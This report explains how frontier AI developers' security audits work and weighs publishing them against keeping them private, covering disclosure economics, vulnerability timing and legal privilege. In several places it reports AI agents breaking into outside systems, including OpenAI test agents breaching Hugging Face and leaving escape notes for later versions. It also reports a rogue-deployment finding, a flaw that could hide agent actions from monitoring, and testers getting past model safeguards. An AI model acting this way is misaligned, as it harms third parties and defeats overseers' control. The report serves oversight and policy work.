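# Publishing independent security audits of AI developers

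## What a security audit of an AI developer is, and what gets published

In a security audit of an AI developer, an outside organisation with access to non-public information checks the company's security controls against stated criteria. Companies in many industries commission such audits, mostly because their customers ask for them. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their audits also matter to people who aren't customers, because a stolen model, or an AI agent that breaks into somebody else's computers, can hurt them too. These people have no right to see the developer's documents, so they learn the outcome of an audit only if the developer or the assessor publishes it.

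*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats security audits as part of a broader practice, in which auditors would use deep access to a company to verify its specific claims about safety and security and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper grades audits by how much the auditor takes on trust, using four "AI Assurance Levels". Its January 2026 survey of the field found that ordinary corporate security auditing is mature and that some leading AI developers buy it, but that outside scrutiny of risks peculiar to AI companies, such as theft of their models, "remains far less developed".

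### What the controls protect, and from whom

A developer guards at least four things. The model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model without the developer's monitoring. The training code would help a rival build a similar model. Customer data includes the documents and conversations that people and businesses send to the model. The sealed test environments, or sandboxes, hold AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) while the developer tests what they can do, including hacking.

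Possible intruders include criminals, rival firms, intelligence services, and people who work for the developer or its suppliers. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, contractors at a data-labelling supplier obtained a key in April 2026 that let them use Mythos Preview, a non-public Anthropic model, outside their assigned work. The newest possible intruders are the developer's own AI agents, which start out inside its network. The main American audit criteria date from 2017, well before any company had such agents.

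That last threat became concrete in the summer of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the agents ran code on 41 of the platform's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July and published a technical report on the intrusion on 26 August. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

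### Five kinds of outside examination

People use "audit" for at least five different exercises. They differ in who does the work, what criteria the assessor uses and how much the assessor gets to see.

In a **penetration test**, the company hires skilled attackers to break into its systems under agreed rules. Brundage and colleagues describe how the testers chain small weaknesses together to reach a concrete goal, such as stealing sensitive data. The testers then write a report that ranks the vulnerabilities by severity, demonstrates the attack path and recommends repairs. Standards for this work include NIST SP 800-115 in the United States and TIBER-EU in European finance, but the most important result is whether the testers got in. An easy break-in is strong evidence that the defences will fail against real attackers of similar skill. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the defences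 are sound, because a government's hackers may have more time, money and talent than anyone the company can hire.

According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, independent third parties regularly run adversarial tests of the company's infrastructure. More is publicly known about a test of one product, ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, attacked it in July 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the CAISI team found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought them useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken remote control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on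 websites where the user had logged in. Because the test covered a product on sale, it doesn't show how well OpenAI protects its model weights.

By "security audit", most companies mean a **controls audit**. The auditor gathers evidence about the measures a company has adopted to meet a list of criteria, such as access reviews and logging. The usual American format is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2), in which an accounting firm applies criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) cover the five categories in their title. An audit may cover a whole company, one division, a single function or a particular type of information.

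CPA Practice Advisor (2017) distinguishes two types of SOC 2 report. A Type I report covers management's description of the system and whether the controls are suitably designed. A Type II report also covers whether the controls operated effectively. Suppose a developer requires two people to approve any copying of the model weights. A Type I auditor can confirm that the rule exists on a given date and would work if followed. A Type II auditor also samples the copies staff made over several months and checks whether each had two approvals.

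The auditor's opinion covers only the system and controls that the company describes. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023), a model document from an industry body, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company has described its system fairly and whether the controls in that description provide "reasonable assurance" that the company meets its commitments. Auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean high but not absolute confidence. Because management writes the description, a favourable opinion can be accurate and still leave out the systems that an outsider most wants to know about.

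For example, OpenAI states that its SOC 2 report for January to June 2025 covers its API Platform (the service through which programmers use its models) and the Enterprise, Edu and Team versions of ChatGPT, under every category except processing integrity. These are the products that organisations buy. The controls around them may well protect the weights of released models too, but the list does not include unreleased models or the sandboxes in which agents train.

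ISO 27001, the other common basis for a controls audit, is an international standard for managing information security. It covers how an organisation assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and reviews its own measures. A certification body checks the management system and issues a certificate. The certificate too applies to a scope that the organisation defines.

A **model evaluation** tests the model directly and the company only indirectly. Evaluators set the model tasks to learn what it can do and what it tends to do. They have no common list of criteria, and Brundage and colleagues found that they use different threat models and scoring rules, usually work through the same interface as customers, and rarely get more than a few weeks before a release. Some evaluators need no permission. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of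 Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They got past the safeguards of each in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Such results are informative about how a model can be misused, but not about whether a thief could copy it.

An **incident investigation** starts from an event, and its criteria are questions of fact: what happened, how far it went, and whether it happened elsewhere. The investigator needs logs, transcripts and people to interview, so the developer usually investigates first and outsiders follow. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, explains that the company's July disclosure was based on a search of about 141,000 transcripts, and that the search had missed some. Preparing transcripts to share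 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, led staff to notice the gap in August. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity.

**Embedded evaluation** is the newest of the five. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. They observe models during training, follow the decisions about them and talk directly to staff. Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. In October, it gave six METR employees company hardware, desks in its offices and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator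 METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Embedded evaluation gives outsiders a broader view of a developer than any other kind of examination. But METR's task is to assess risk, and an accounting firm that knows far less about AI may still be more methodical in checking who has access to a server.

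### From certificate to full report

The results of any kind of examination can reach the public in several forms. The least informative is a certificate, which names the company, the standard, the scope and the dates. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) is similar. It is a grid of check marks for SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and the related privacy standard ISO 27701 across eight enterprise products. Readers learn that a product passed, but not what the auditor found.

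An attestation goes a little further, since the assessor signs a statement that the controls meet the criteria. A SOC 3 report is a shorter version of a SOC 2 report for general readers. It includes the auditor's opinion but omits the detailed tests and results. In June 2026, stackposture, a small website that tracks vendors' certificates, listed OpenAI's SOC 3 report as public and its SOC 2 report as available only under a non-disclosure agreement.

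That restriction is normal. A SOC 2 report describes the company's system and controls in detail, as the Journal of Accountancy explains, and a Type II report adds the auditor's tests and their results. CPA Practice Advisor lists the permitted readers as customers, regulators, suppliers, directors and other key stakeholders. OpenAI offers its report to customers with an account on its trust portal. But a company can choose to publish its report. ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), which covers the British cloud-services firm for the year to July 2025, is on the firm's public website, although its pages are labelled "Commercial in Confidence".

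Developers usually report outside model evaluations in a paragraph of the system card, the document they publish with a new model. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little about their methods. Google DeepMind frequently refers to third-party assessment without naming the assessors.

A summary gives the main findings without the evidence. In a pilot between 21 July and 11 August 2026, the nonprofit evaluators METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. The public still learned of a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of agent actions from monitoring, which a certificate would not have revealed.

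A redacted report gives readers the assessor's own text with some passages removed. In November METR published an analysis of the pace of AI development at Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged "We redacted a lot" and accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder for others to check. Assessors can also withhold material themselves. GAO, for example, left out the prompts and methods its investigators had used, and its detailed findings do not identify the platforms.

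METR (2026) published its full review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, in original and updated versions, with an appendix on how the review was done. The section covered the danger that Anthropic's models might automate research and development. METR assessed the argument about risk and did not inspect the company's security controls.

The ranking from certificate to full report is rough, because a reader can learn more from a long report with a few redactions than from an unredacted one that covers a single product.

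### What the developers publish about their own security

As of late 2026, a limited search of news coverage found no full independent security audit of a frontier developer published by the company or its auditor. A fuller document may be available in some company's customer portal.

The nearest thing to a cross-company examination is METR's Frontier Risk Report, which concerns whether developers can contain their own agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluators had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used them. They concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR's summary lists capabilities, alignment and monitoring as the study's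 subjects, but not theft of weights.

Developers also publish reports on themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers model weight security, sandboxing, and what the company redacts. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, compares nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and records which have published a safety framework, a document setting out how a developer will manage severe risks.

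The table covers documents that bear on security or containment, and reviews published under similar rules. A dash means that the search found nothing, but a document may still exist. The table includes SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates only for OpenAI, though other companies may hold them.

| Developer | Published by the developer | Published by outsiders with non-public access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | List of products with SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits; technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion | Summary of the pilot review of its monitoring; Frontier Risk Report |
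| Anthropic | Risk report, with redactions; accounts of four incidents | Full review of one risk argument; redacted report on pace of development; Frontier Risk Report |
| Google DeepMind | Safety framework; mentions of unnamed outside assessors | Frontier Risk Report |
| Meta | Safety framework | Frontier Risk Report |
| xAI | Safety framework | — |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | No safety framework as of mid-2026 | — |
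| Mistral | No full safety framework as of mid-2026 | — |

Two nonprofits that compared these publications found shortcomings. In July, the Future of Life Institute found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits", and it urged Google DeepMind and Meta in particular to establish some. It credited Anthropic with a commitment to third-party audits. Its evidence ends on 3 June, before the summer's incidents. In August, Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers on six practices, including how far they allow outside review. Seetharaman's *Une étude révèle que les entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA ne sont pas* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F. Guidelight based its grades on dozens of reports on the companies' safety practices, so a poor grade may reflect limited disclosure as much as weak security.

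A company's own report can include unflattering findings. In its August risk report, Anthropic revealed that filters meant to block conversations about biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms its outside contractors used. Clubic reported that the gap affected about 50,000 people and nearly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had a model search the exchanges, and staff who read the conversations it flagged found no clearly worrying malicious use. Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered problems of the same kind had become more likely. In October, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

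## Reasons to publish audit reports and reasons to keep them private

A developer that has paid for an audit knows more about its own security than outsiders do, and it can prove what it knows by publishing the report. Economists' best-known result about sellers in this position is that buyers should take a seller's silence as a sign of poor quality, so nearly every seller ends up disclosing. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) gave the argument its standard form. As far as news coverage shows, no frontier developer has published a full independent security audit, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must be wrong for AI developers, who would otherwise publish without being pressed.

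### Why silence should count against a developer

Suppose every developer has had an honest audit that scores its security from 0 to 100, and the scores are spread evenly over that range. A developer can publish its true score or stay silent, but it can't lie. Readers know all this. They rate a developer at its true score if it publishes and at the average score of the silent group if it doesn't. Every developer wants the highest rating it can get.

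Suppose developers' audit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If no developer publishes, readers assume each scored 50, the average. A developer that scored 80 can gain 30 points by publishing, and every other developer above 50 gains too, so they all publish. The remaining scores run from 0 to 50, so readers lower their estimate for silent developers to 25. A developer that scored 40 benefited from silence when readers assumed it had scored 50, but now it gains 15 points by publishing. Once every developer above 25 has published, the average of the rest falls to 12.5, and further rounds of publishing lower it towards zero. Economists call this process unravelling. At the end, only a developer with the lowest possible score has no reason to publish, and readers can infer its score from its silence.

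Real sellers disclose much less than this. In 1998 the National Restaurant Association strongly opposed a rule that would require restaurants in Los Angeles County to display their hygiene grades. If diners had already taken non-disclosure as proof of a dirty kitchen, most restaurants would have had nothing to fear from the rule. The first theoretical question in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the research by Dranove and Jin (2010), is why unravelling fails.

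### Two ways for silence to last

One explanation is that publishing hurts the developer through lawyers' fees, staff time for redactions, and whatever rivals and litigants gain from the report. Suppose this is equivalent to losing 10 points, so a developer with score x gets x − 10 by publishing. If everyone below x stays silent, the silent group averages x/2. A developer on the borderline is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so x − 10 = x/2, which gives x = 20. Developers below 20 stay silent, and readers credit them with the group's average of 10. A developer that scored 15, for example, would get 5 by publishing and 10 by staying silent.

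The borderline score is always twice the cost of publication. If the cost rises from 10 to 20 points, the share of developers that don't publish rises from a fifth to two-fifths, and at a cost of 50 nobody publishes. A fairly small increase in the expected cost can therefore stop many developers from publishing.

Ronald Dye described another explanation in 1985. Some sellers have no evidence to disclose, and buyers can't tell them from sellers who are hiding something. Take 200 developers, of which 100 have never had an audit. The unaudited developers have an average quality of 50, so they bring 5,000 points to the silent group. The other 100 have audits with evenly spread scores. If those below some score t stay silent, there are t of them, with an average of t/2, and they bring t²/2 points. The average of the whole silent group is

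(5,000 + t²/2) / (100 + t).

An audited developer on the borderline gets t whether or not it publishes, so this average must equal t. That simplifies to t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, so t is about 41.

About 41 of the 100 audited developers can keep a poor result private. Their average score is about 21, but readers assume it is 41. This hurts the unaudited developers, because readers assume 41 for them too, although their average is 50. As audits become more common, a smaller share of audited developers can hide a poor result. If only a tenth of developers had no audit, only those scoring below 24 could do so.

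If readers know which developers have had an audit, an audited developer that says nothing can no longer pass for an unaudited one. Unravelling then starts again, limited only by the drawbacks of publishing. **Publishing the fact that an audit took place therefore matters as much as publishing the report.** It is also much less risky, because an attacker learns almost nothing from the assessor's name, the dates and the scope. The record should list every audit that the developer commissioned, because otherwise the developer could publish only the favourable ones.

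A weakness of this remedy is that an AI developer can decide not to commission an audit when it expects a bad result, whereas Dye's unaudited sellers don't choose to lack evidence. A duty to reveal every audit might even lead some developers to commission fewer. Readers would then have to treat the absence of an audit as a bad sign, at least for a company that can easily afford one.

OpenAI already publishes a grid showing which of its commercial services are certified. For systems the grid leaves out, such as unreleased models, outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer had a poor audit or none.

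There is also a simpler reason to keep a report private, which is that publishing it earns the developer little once business customers have seen it. The model depends on readers' opinions being worth something to the developer. Business customers are the readers whose opinions bring in revenue, and they can often see the detailed report under a non-disclosure agreement.

### What other people gain from a published report

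The case for publication therefore depends mostly on benefits to people other than the developer. One benefit is that outsiders can check what a company claims. After METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system, the company told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the repairs, The Straits Times reported, and because they disclosed this, readers know to be cautious about the claim. Other experts can also check the assessors' work if the published text describes the tests.

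OpenAI has endorsed this reasoning. In November 2026, it announced agreements with four assessors of AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that public reporting "can give people a clearer view" of how developers evaluate and manage risks. OpenAI also gave a partly political reason, saying that the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

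Other developers can learn from a failure without suffering it themselves. Four days after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the platform's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said publicly that he had asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). Any company that runs hacking tests in sandboxes could use those details to check its own sandboxes. The company that publishes them bears the embarrassment but gets only a small part of the benefit, so a developer that considers only its own interests will publish too little.

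Sharing may still give the developer some protection. eWeek's *How Sharing Thwarts Hacks* describes a paper in which Schechter and Smith, two Harvard researchers, argued that attackers will avoid companies known to share data about attacks. An intruder who has found a flaw in a common program wants to use it against many targets, which a victim can prevent by warning the others. The argument applies to off-the-shelf software, but not to a spy who wants one particular developer's model weights, because that spy has no other targets to lose.

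Customers, insurers and governments could also act on published reports. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, expects large companies to make audits a condition of purchase. He also expects insurers to ask for them before covering AI developers or businesses that depend heavily on AI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. This is a better argument for having audits than for publishing them, since a large customer or an insurer can demand a private copy. Publication helps those without that bargaining power, including small customers, researchers, journalists and people a stolen model could harm.

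### Reports that help attackers

The most obvious objection to publishing is that a list of weaknesses shows intruders where to look. Computer scientists often reply that secrecy is a poor defence and that open criticism makes systems stronger. Military planners tend to believe the opposite. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) explains when each side is likely to be right. It considers how much a disclosure helps attackers, by revealing something they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by showing them what to repair. Rating each effect as high or low gives four cases, and an audit report can contain material from all four.

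| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | *Public domain:* the assessor's name, the dates and the scope | *Open source:* the design of a common control, which other experts can criticise |
| **Much help to attackers** | *Military:* the location of an unrepaired weakness in one developer's network | *Information sharing:* a method of escaping from a sandbox that several developers use |

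Swire named the four cases, and the examples apply them to audits. The objection to publishing is strongest for an unrepaired weakness that exists at only one company, because outsiders can't repair it and publishing its location helps only intruders. The objection is much weaker for the audit's scope, dates or overall conclusion.

Swire also considered how many attempts an attacker gets. A hidden trap works well against someone who can try only once, but much less well against someone who can easily probe the defences, learn from each failure and try again. He named firewalls, mass-market software and encryption as systems that attackers can probe repeatedly. A public chatbot is similar, since anyone with an account can keep testing its safeguards. Secrecy about the layout of the store that holds the model weights is useful, however, if an intruder there risks detection at every step.

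Keeping an audit report private is less useful against the developer's own agents, which start inside the network and may run many times. ITPro, citing Reuters' sources, reported that one of OpenAI's agents left notes on its attack for later versions, and the notes are thought to have included ways of breaking out of closed environments. If so, the next agent could have learned these methods even if no report had been published.

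Swire's model can't be used to determine how much to publish, because its variables are ranked only "high" or "low". Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* noted this lack of numbers while praising a draft of the article. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws revealed through full disclosure with attacks on flaws revealed through more limited channels. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report. Many users may each have to install a repair for a software flaw, whereas a developer that finds a weakness in its own network can repair it once and then publish. The result therefore supports careful timing more than permanent secrecy.

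Software companies already have a practice for disclosing security flaws, called **coordinated vulnerability disclosure**. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and publishes afterwards. The finder usually sets a deadline so that the maker can't keep the flaw secret by never fixing it.

AI developers follow versions of this practice when they find flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out deadlines for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic aims to share details of critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and of all others after 45 days, or when a repair is released, if that is sooner. Its earlier deadline was 90 days. A software maker that is making progress can have another 14 days, but the period drops to seven days if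 attackers are actively using the flaw. Once a repair exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the repair.

OpenAI gives software makers more control. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company reports flaws privately, does not commit to a strict publication timeline, and usually publishes only with the maker's consent. It allows exceptions, for instance when attackers are already using the flaw or the maker is unlikely to act.

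Neither policy covers an assessor's findings about the developer's own systems, but the same timing could work for them. Suppose an assessor reports a serious weakness on 1 March and the developer repairs it on 20 March. Under rules like Anthropic's, the public would learn of the weakness on 20 March and get the technical details around 19 April. If the developer instead had not repaired it by 31 March, the assessor could publish its existence and severity but not its location. Such a rule would answer most of the objection about attackers.

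The comparison is weaker in two respects. An independent researcher can publish without the software maker's consent, which is why the deadline puts pressure on the maker, whereas an assessor bound by a confidentiality agreement may not be free to publish. Some weaknesses also take far longer than 30 days to repair, perhaps because the developer has to replace hardware or rebuild how its staff access the models. Publishing full details of such a weakness on a fixed date would put the weights at risk to punish a slow company.

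### Trade secrets

A report can also help competitors. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats the effect of a disclosure on security and its effect on competition as two largely independent questions. The distinction is useful because a developer can describe a redaction as a security measure when it mainly protects a commercial advantage. Readers could judge redactions better if the developer labeled each one "security" or "commercial".

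Developers have a legitimate commercial reason to keep some audit findings private. An assessor who studies how agents behave during training may describe training methods that a rival would like to copy. An audit of security controls seldom needs to include such details. For example, an assessor can report that six of forty systems holding model weights let one employee acting alone copy the weights, without revealing anything about how the company trained the model.

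Deciding what to publish is hardest when the confidential information is also the evidence. Developers and evaluators have already disagreed over this in contract talks, and Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic serán investigados por prácticas internas de privacidad y seguridad* (2026) points out that information a company calls confidential may be essential for understanding how serious a failure is. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential and that the public would need experts to interpret them anyway. They propose that auditors see the confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. This is reasonable for trade secrets, but it means readers have to trust the auditor about evidence they might otherwise have checked themselves.

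### Lawyers and the written record

Publication may also make people less candid. Engineers may tell an assessor less if they expect their words to appear in the press, and an assessor may use softer language in a public report. The best evidence for this kind of effect comes from investigations after data breaches in the United States, where lawyers have tried to keep security reports out of court.

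Companies rely on two legal protections to keep audit reports private. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and its lawyers, and it can extend to a consultant the lawyers hire to help them give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation. A security report that the company would have wanted anyway, to repair its systems, is hard to protect under either.

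The leading example is a ruling on Capital One, an American bank. In July 2019, the bank discovered a breach that affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Its outside lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for such work, and the lawyers' letter hiring the firm adopted that contract's terms. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020), Mandiant's report went first to the lawyers and later to the bank's board, its financial regulators, its external auditor and about 50 employees outside the legal department.

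Customers who were suing the bank demanded the report. The court asked whether litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote it, and whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report if litigation had not been likely. Litigation was plainly likely, but the bank couldn't show that the report would have been different without it. The judge noted that the lawyers' letter and the earlier contract described identical work, and he took the report's wide circulation as further evidence that it had a business purpose. In June 2020, he upheld an order to give the report to the plaintiffs. The order did not make the report public, and CyberScoop observed that such reports on prominent breaches are rarely made public.

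Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) lists the factors that American courts have weighed in such disputes, both before and after this ruling. Courts are less likely to protect a report that circulates among technical staff, is paid for from the technology budget, or recommends repairs, and the law firm advises clients to leave repair work out of the consultant's assignment. A useful audit report has all three features. A developer that wants its engineers to read the findings and act on them should assume that a court may order it to produce the report.

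Many companies have responded by putting less in writing. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed 69 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they routinely told them not to. One lawyer estimated that about 75 per cent of their cases had produced written reports before the Capital One ruling and that more than 75 per cent now produced none. An investigator said that fewer than 5 per cent of cases had a formal report, because "we would have to document all the screw ups."

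The reports that did get written were often guarded. Nearly every lawyer helped draft them, and one told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". Lawyers also commonly asked investigators not to recommend improvements and refused to give written material to insurers and regulators. Some even kept reports from the client's own IT staff, who had to repair the systems, according to an earlier Lawfare article by the same researchers, *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine*.

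Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what caused it, and they didn't interview companies' in-house lawyers. Their findings are mainly about lawyers' control over documents, so they support the claim about engineers' candour only indirectly.

The findings show that the prospect of a court case discouraged written reports even when nobody planned to publish them, so keeping reports private doesn't guarantee frankness. But a promise to publish would give lawyers another reason to weaken the text. This effect is probably smaller for a routine controls audit, because the auditing standard already requires a particular kind of written report. It is likely to be largest for incident investigations, which are also the reports that other developers would learn most from.

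A company can reduce the conflict by running two investigations, one for its lawyers and one for its engineers. A court accepted this arrangement after a breach at the retailer Target, but another court rejected it in a case against the law firm Clark Hill, where nothing showed that the supposed business investigation had done any work on the incident. An AI developer could publish the results of the engineers' investigation and keep the lawyers' advice private. But the assessors running the published investigation would need access to all the logs, or only the lawyers would learn the important facts.

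Schwarcz and colleagues propose that the law keep material from an incident response confidential, whether or not a lawyer supervised the response. In exchange, the company would have to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. Companies could then investigate frankly, and outsiders would still get the facts. The proposal depends on a good list of required disclosures, because anything left off the list would become easier to hide than it is now.

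### Lawsuits

The lawyers are cautious because they fear that a published finding will become evidence. That fear is realistic. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reported the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". Any developer's lawyers would expect a published list of unrepaired weaknesses to be used in a similar suit.

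Keeping the report private gives a developer only limited protection, because plaintiffs may still get it through the court, as they did in the Capital One case. If careless security injured someone, the damages compensate the victim and give the company a reason to improve, so a developer's legal costs aren't purely a loss to society.

Publication can put a careful company in a worse position than a careless one. A developer that commissions an audit, finds a weakness and reports it creates a record that it knew about the weakness, while a developer that never looked has no such record. Legal risk is also greatest for developers with bad results, because they have the most to be sued over. In the model above, publication therefore has a higher cost for the developers whose results readers most need to see.

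Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk of publishing by limiting how plaintiffs may use a report while keeping liability for the underlying harm. Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith auditing and safety research. The protection would depend on auditors following established best practices, and it should not leave nobody liable for a harm. A safe harbor that also excused the developer for ignoring the auditor's findings would remove much of the reason for the audit.

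### Different versions for different readers

Most of these objections apply to particular passages or readers, and rarely to the whole report. This is a reason for tiered disclosure, in which different groups receive different versions of the same report. Brundage and colleagues recommend summaries or redacted reports for outsiders, and full reports for boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. The table shows one way to combine tiered disclosure with the timing rules of coordinated disclosure.

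| Reader | What the reader could receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The fact of the audit, the assessor, the scope and the overall conclusion; the number of findings at each severity and how many remain open; technical accounts of repaired weaknesses | The first items when the audit ends; technical accounts about 30 days after each repair |
| Customers and insurers | Tests, results and findings for the services they use or insure, under a non-disclosure agreement | When the assessor completes the report |
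| Government | The full report, including the details of open weaknesses | Serious findings at once; the rest on completion |

When an audit report is redacted, the public can't see most of the evidence. Readers can see that an assessor recorded three serious findings, but they can't judge whether a fourth deserved the same rating. They also can't easily tell whether a passage was removed for security or to protect the developer's reputation. Publishing the number of unresolved findings partly makes up for this, because readers can track a developer's count from year to year and ask why it has not fallen.

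Customers see more detail than the public but can't talk about it. A customer that finds a worrying passage may cancel its contract or demand a fix, while other people learn nothing. A bank that uses a developer's model also wants to know whether its own documents are safe, and has much less reason to ask about the theft of an unreleased model it doesn't use. If developers showed detailed reports only to customers, assessors could thoroughly check the protection of customer data for years and still neglect the security of the model weights.

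Giving full reports to a government agency loses the least information, and the agency can act on behalf of people who have no contract with the developer. But if the agency does nothing, voters can't know that it was warned. An agency that held full reports on every frontier developer would also be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services, because they could use the reports as a guide to breaking into all of those companies.

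Developers also have a legal reason to hesitate. American courts disagree on whether a company that gives a confidential document to a regulator can still withhold it from private plaintiffs, according to Schwarcz and colleagues. Congress removed that doubt for some incident reports in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which lets companies keep their legal protections when they report certain incidents to the federal government. A similar rule for security audits would let a developer give a regulator the full report and still withhold it from private plaintiffs.

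## Who chooses the assessor and who controls the text

When a frontier AI developer is audited, it makes or can veto most of the decisions about who does the assessment, who pays for it, which systems the assessor can access and what stays secret. These decisions come long before anyone decides which readers get which version of the report. The publicly known terms of such arrangements come mainly from evaluations of AI models and of the systems that monitor agents. Contracts for ordinary security audits are rarely public, but those audits involve the same steps and give the company the same opportunities to shape the result.

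### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Both statements appear in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a 13 October article about what the two companies were seeking in private. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

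OpenAI set out principles for outside assessment the same month. As Reuters summarised them, the developer and the assessor should agree on scope and access before testing begins, and they should disclose methods and conflicts of interest. The assessor controls its findings, while the developer may protect sensitive information. The last two provisions can conflict, so it matters a lot who settles disputes.

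Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. The signatories want evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access to developers, and protection from retaliation. Protection matters because a developer that leaves the report unchanged can still punish the assessor by not inviting it back.

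Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* on 30 September 2026. In it, the group proposed that evaluators should try to verify or falsify particular safety claims made by a developer and report the results publicly. It warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

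### Choosing the assessor

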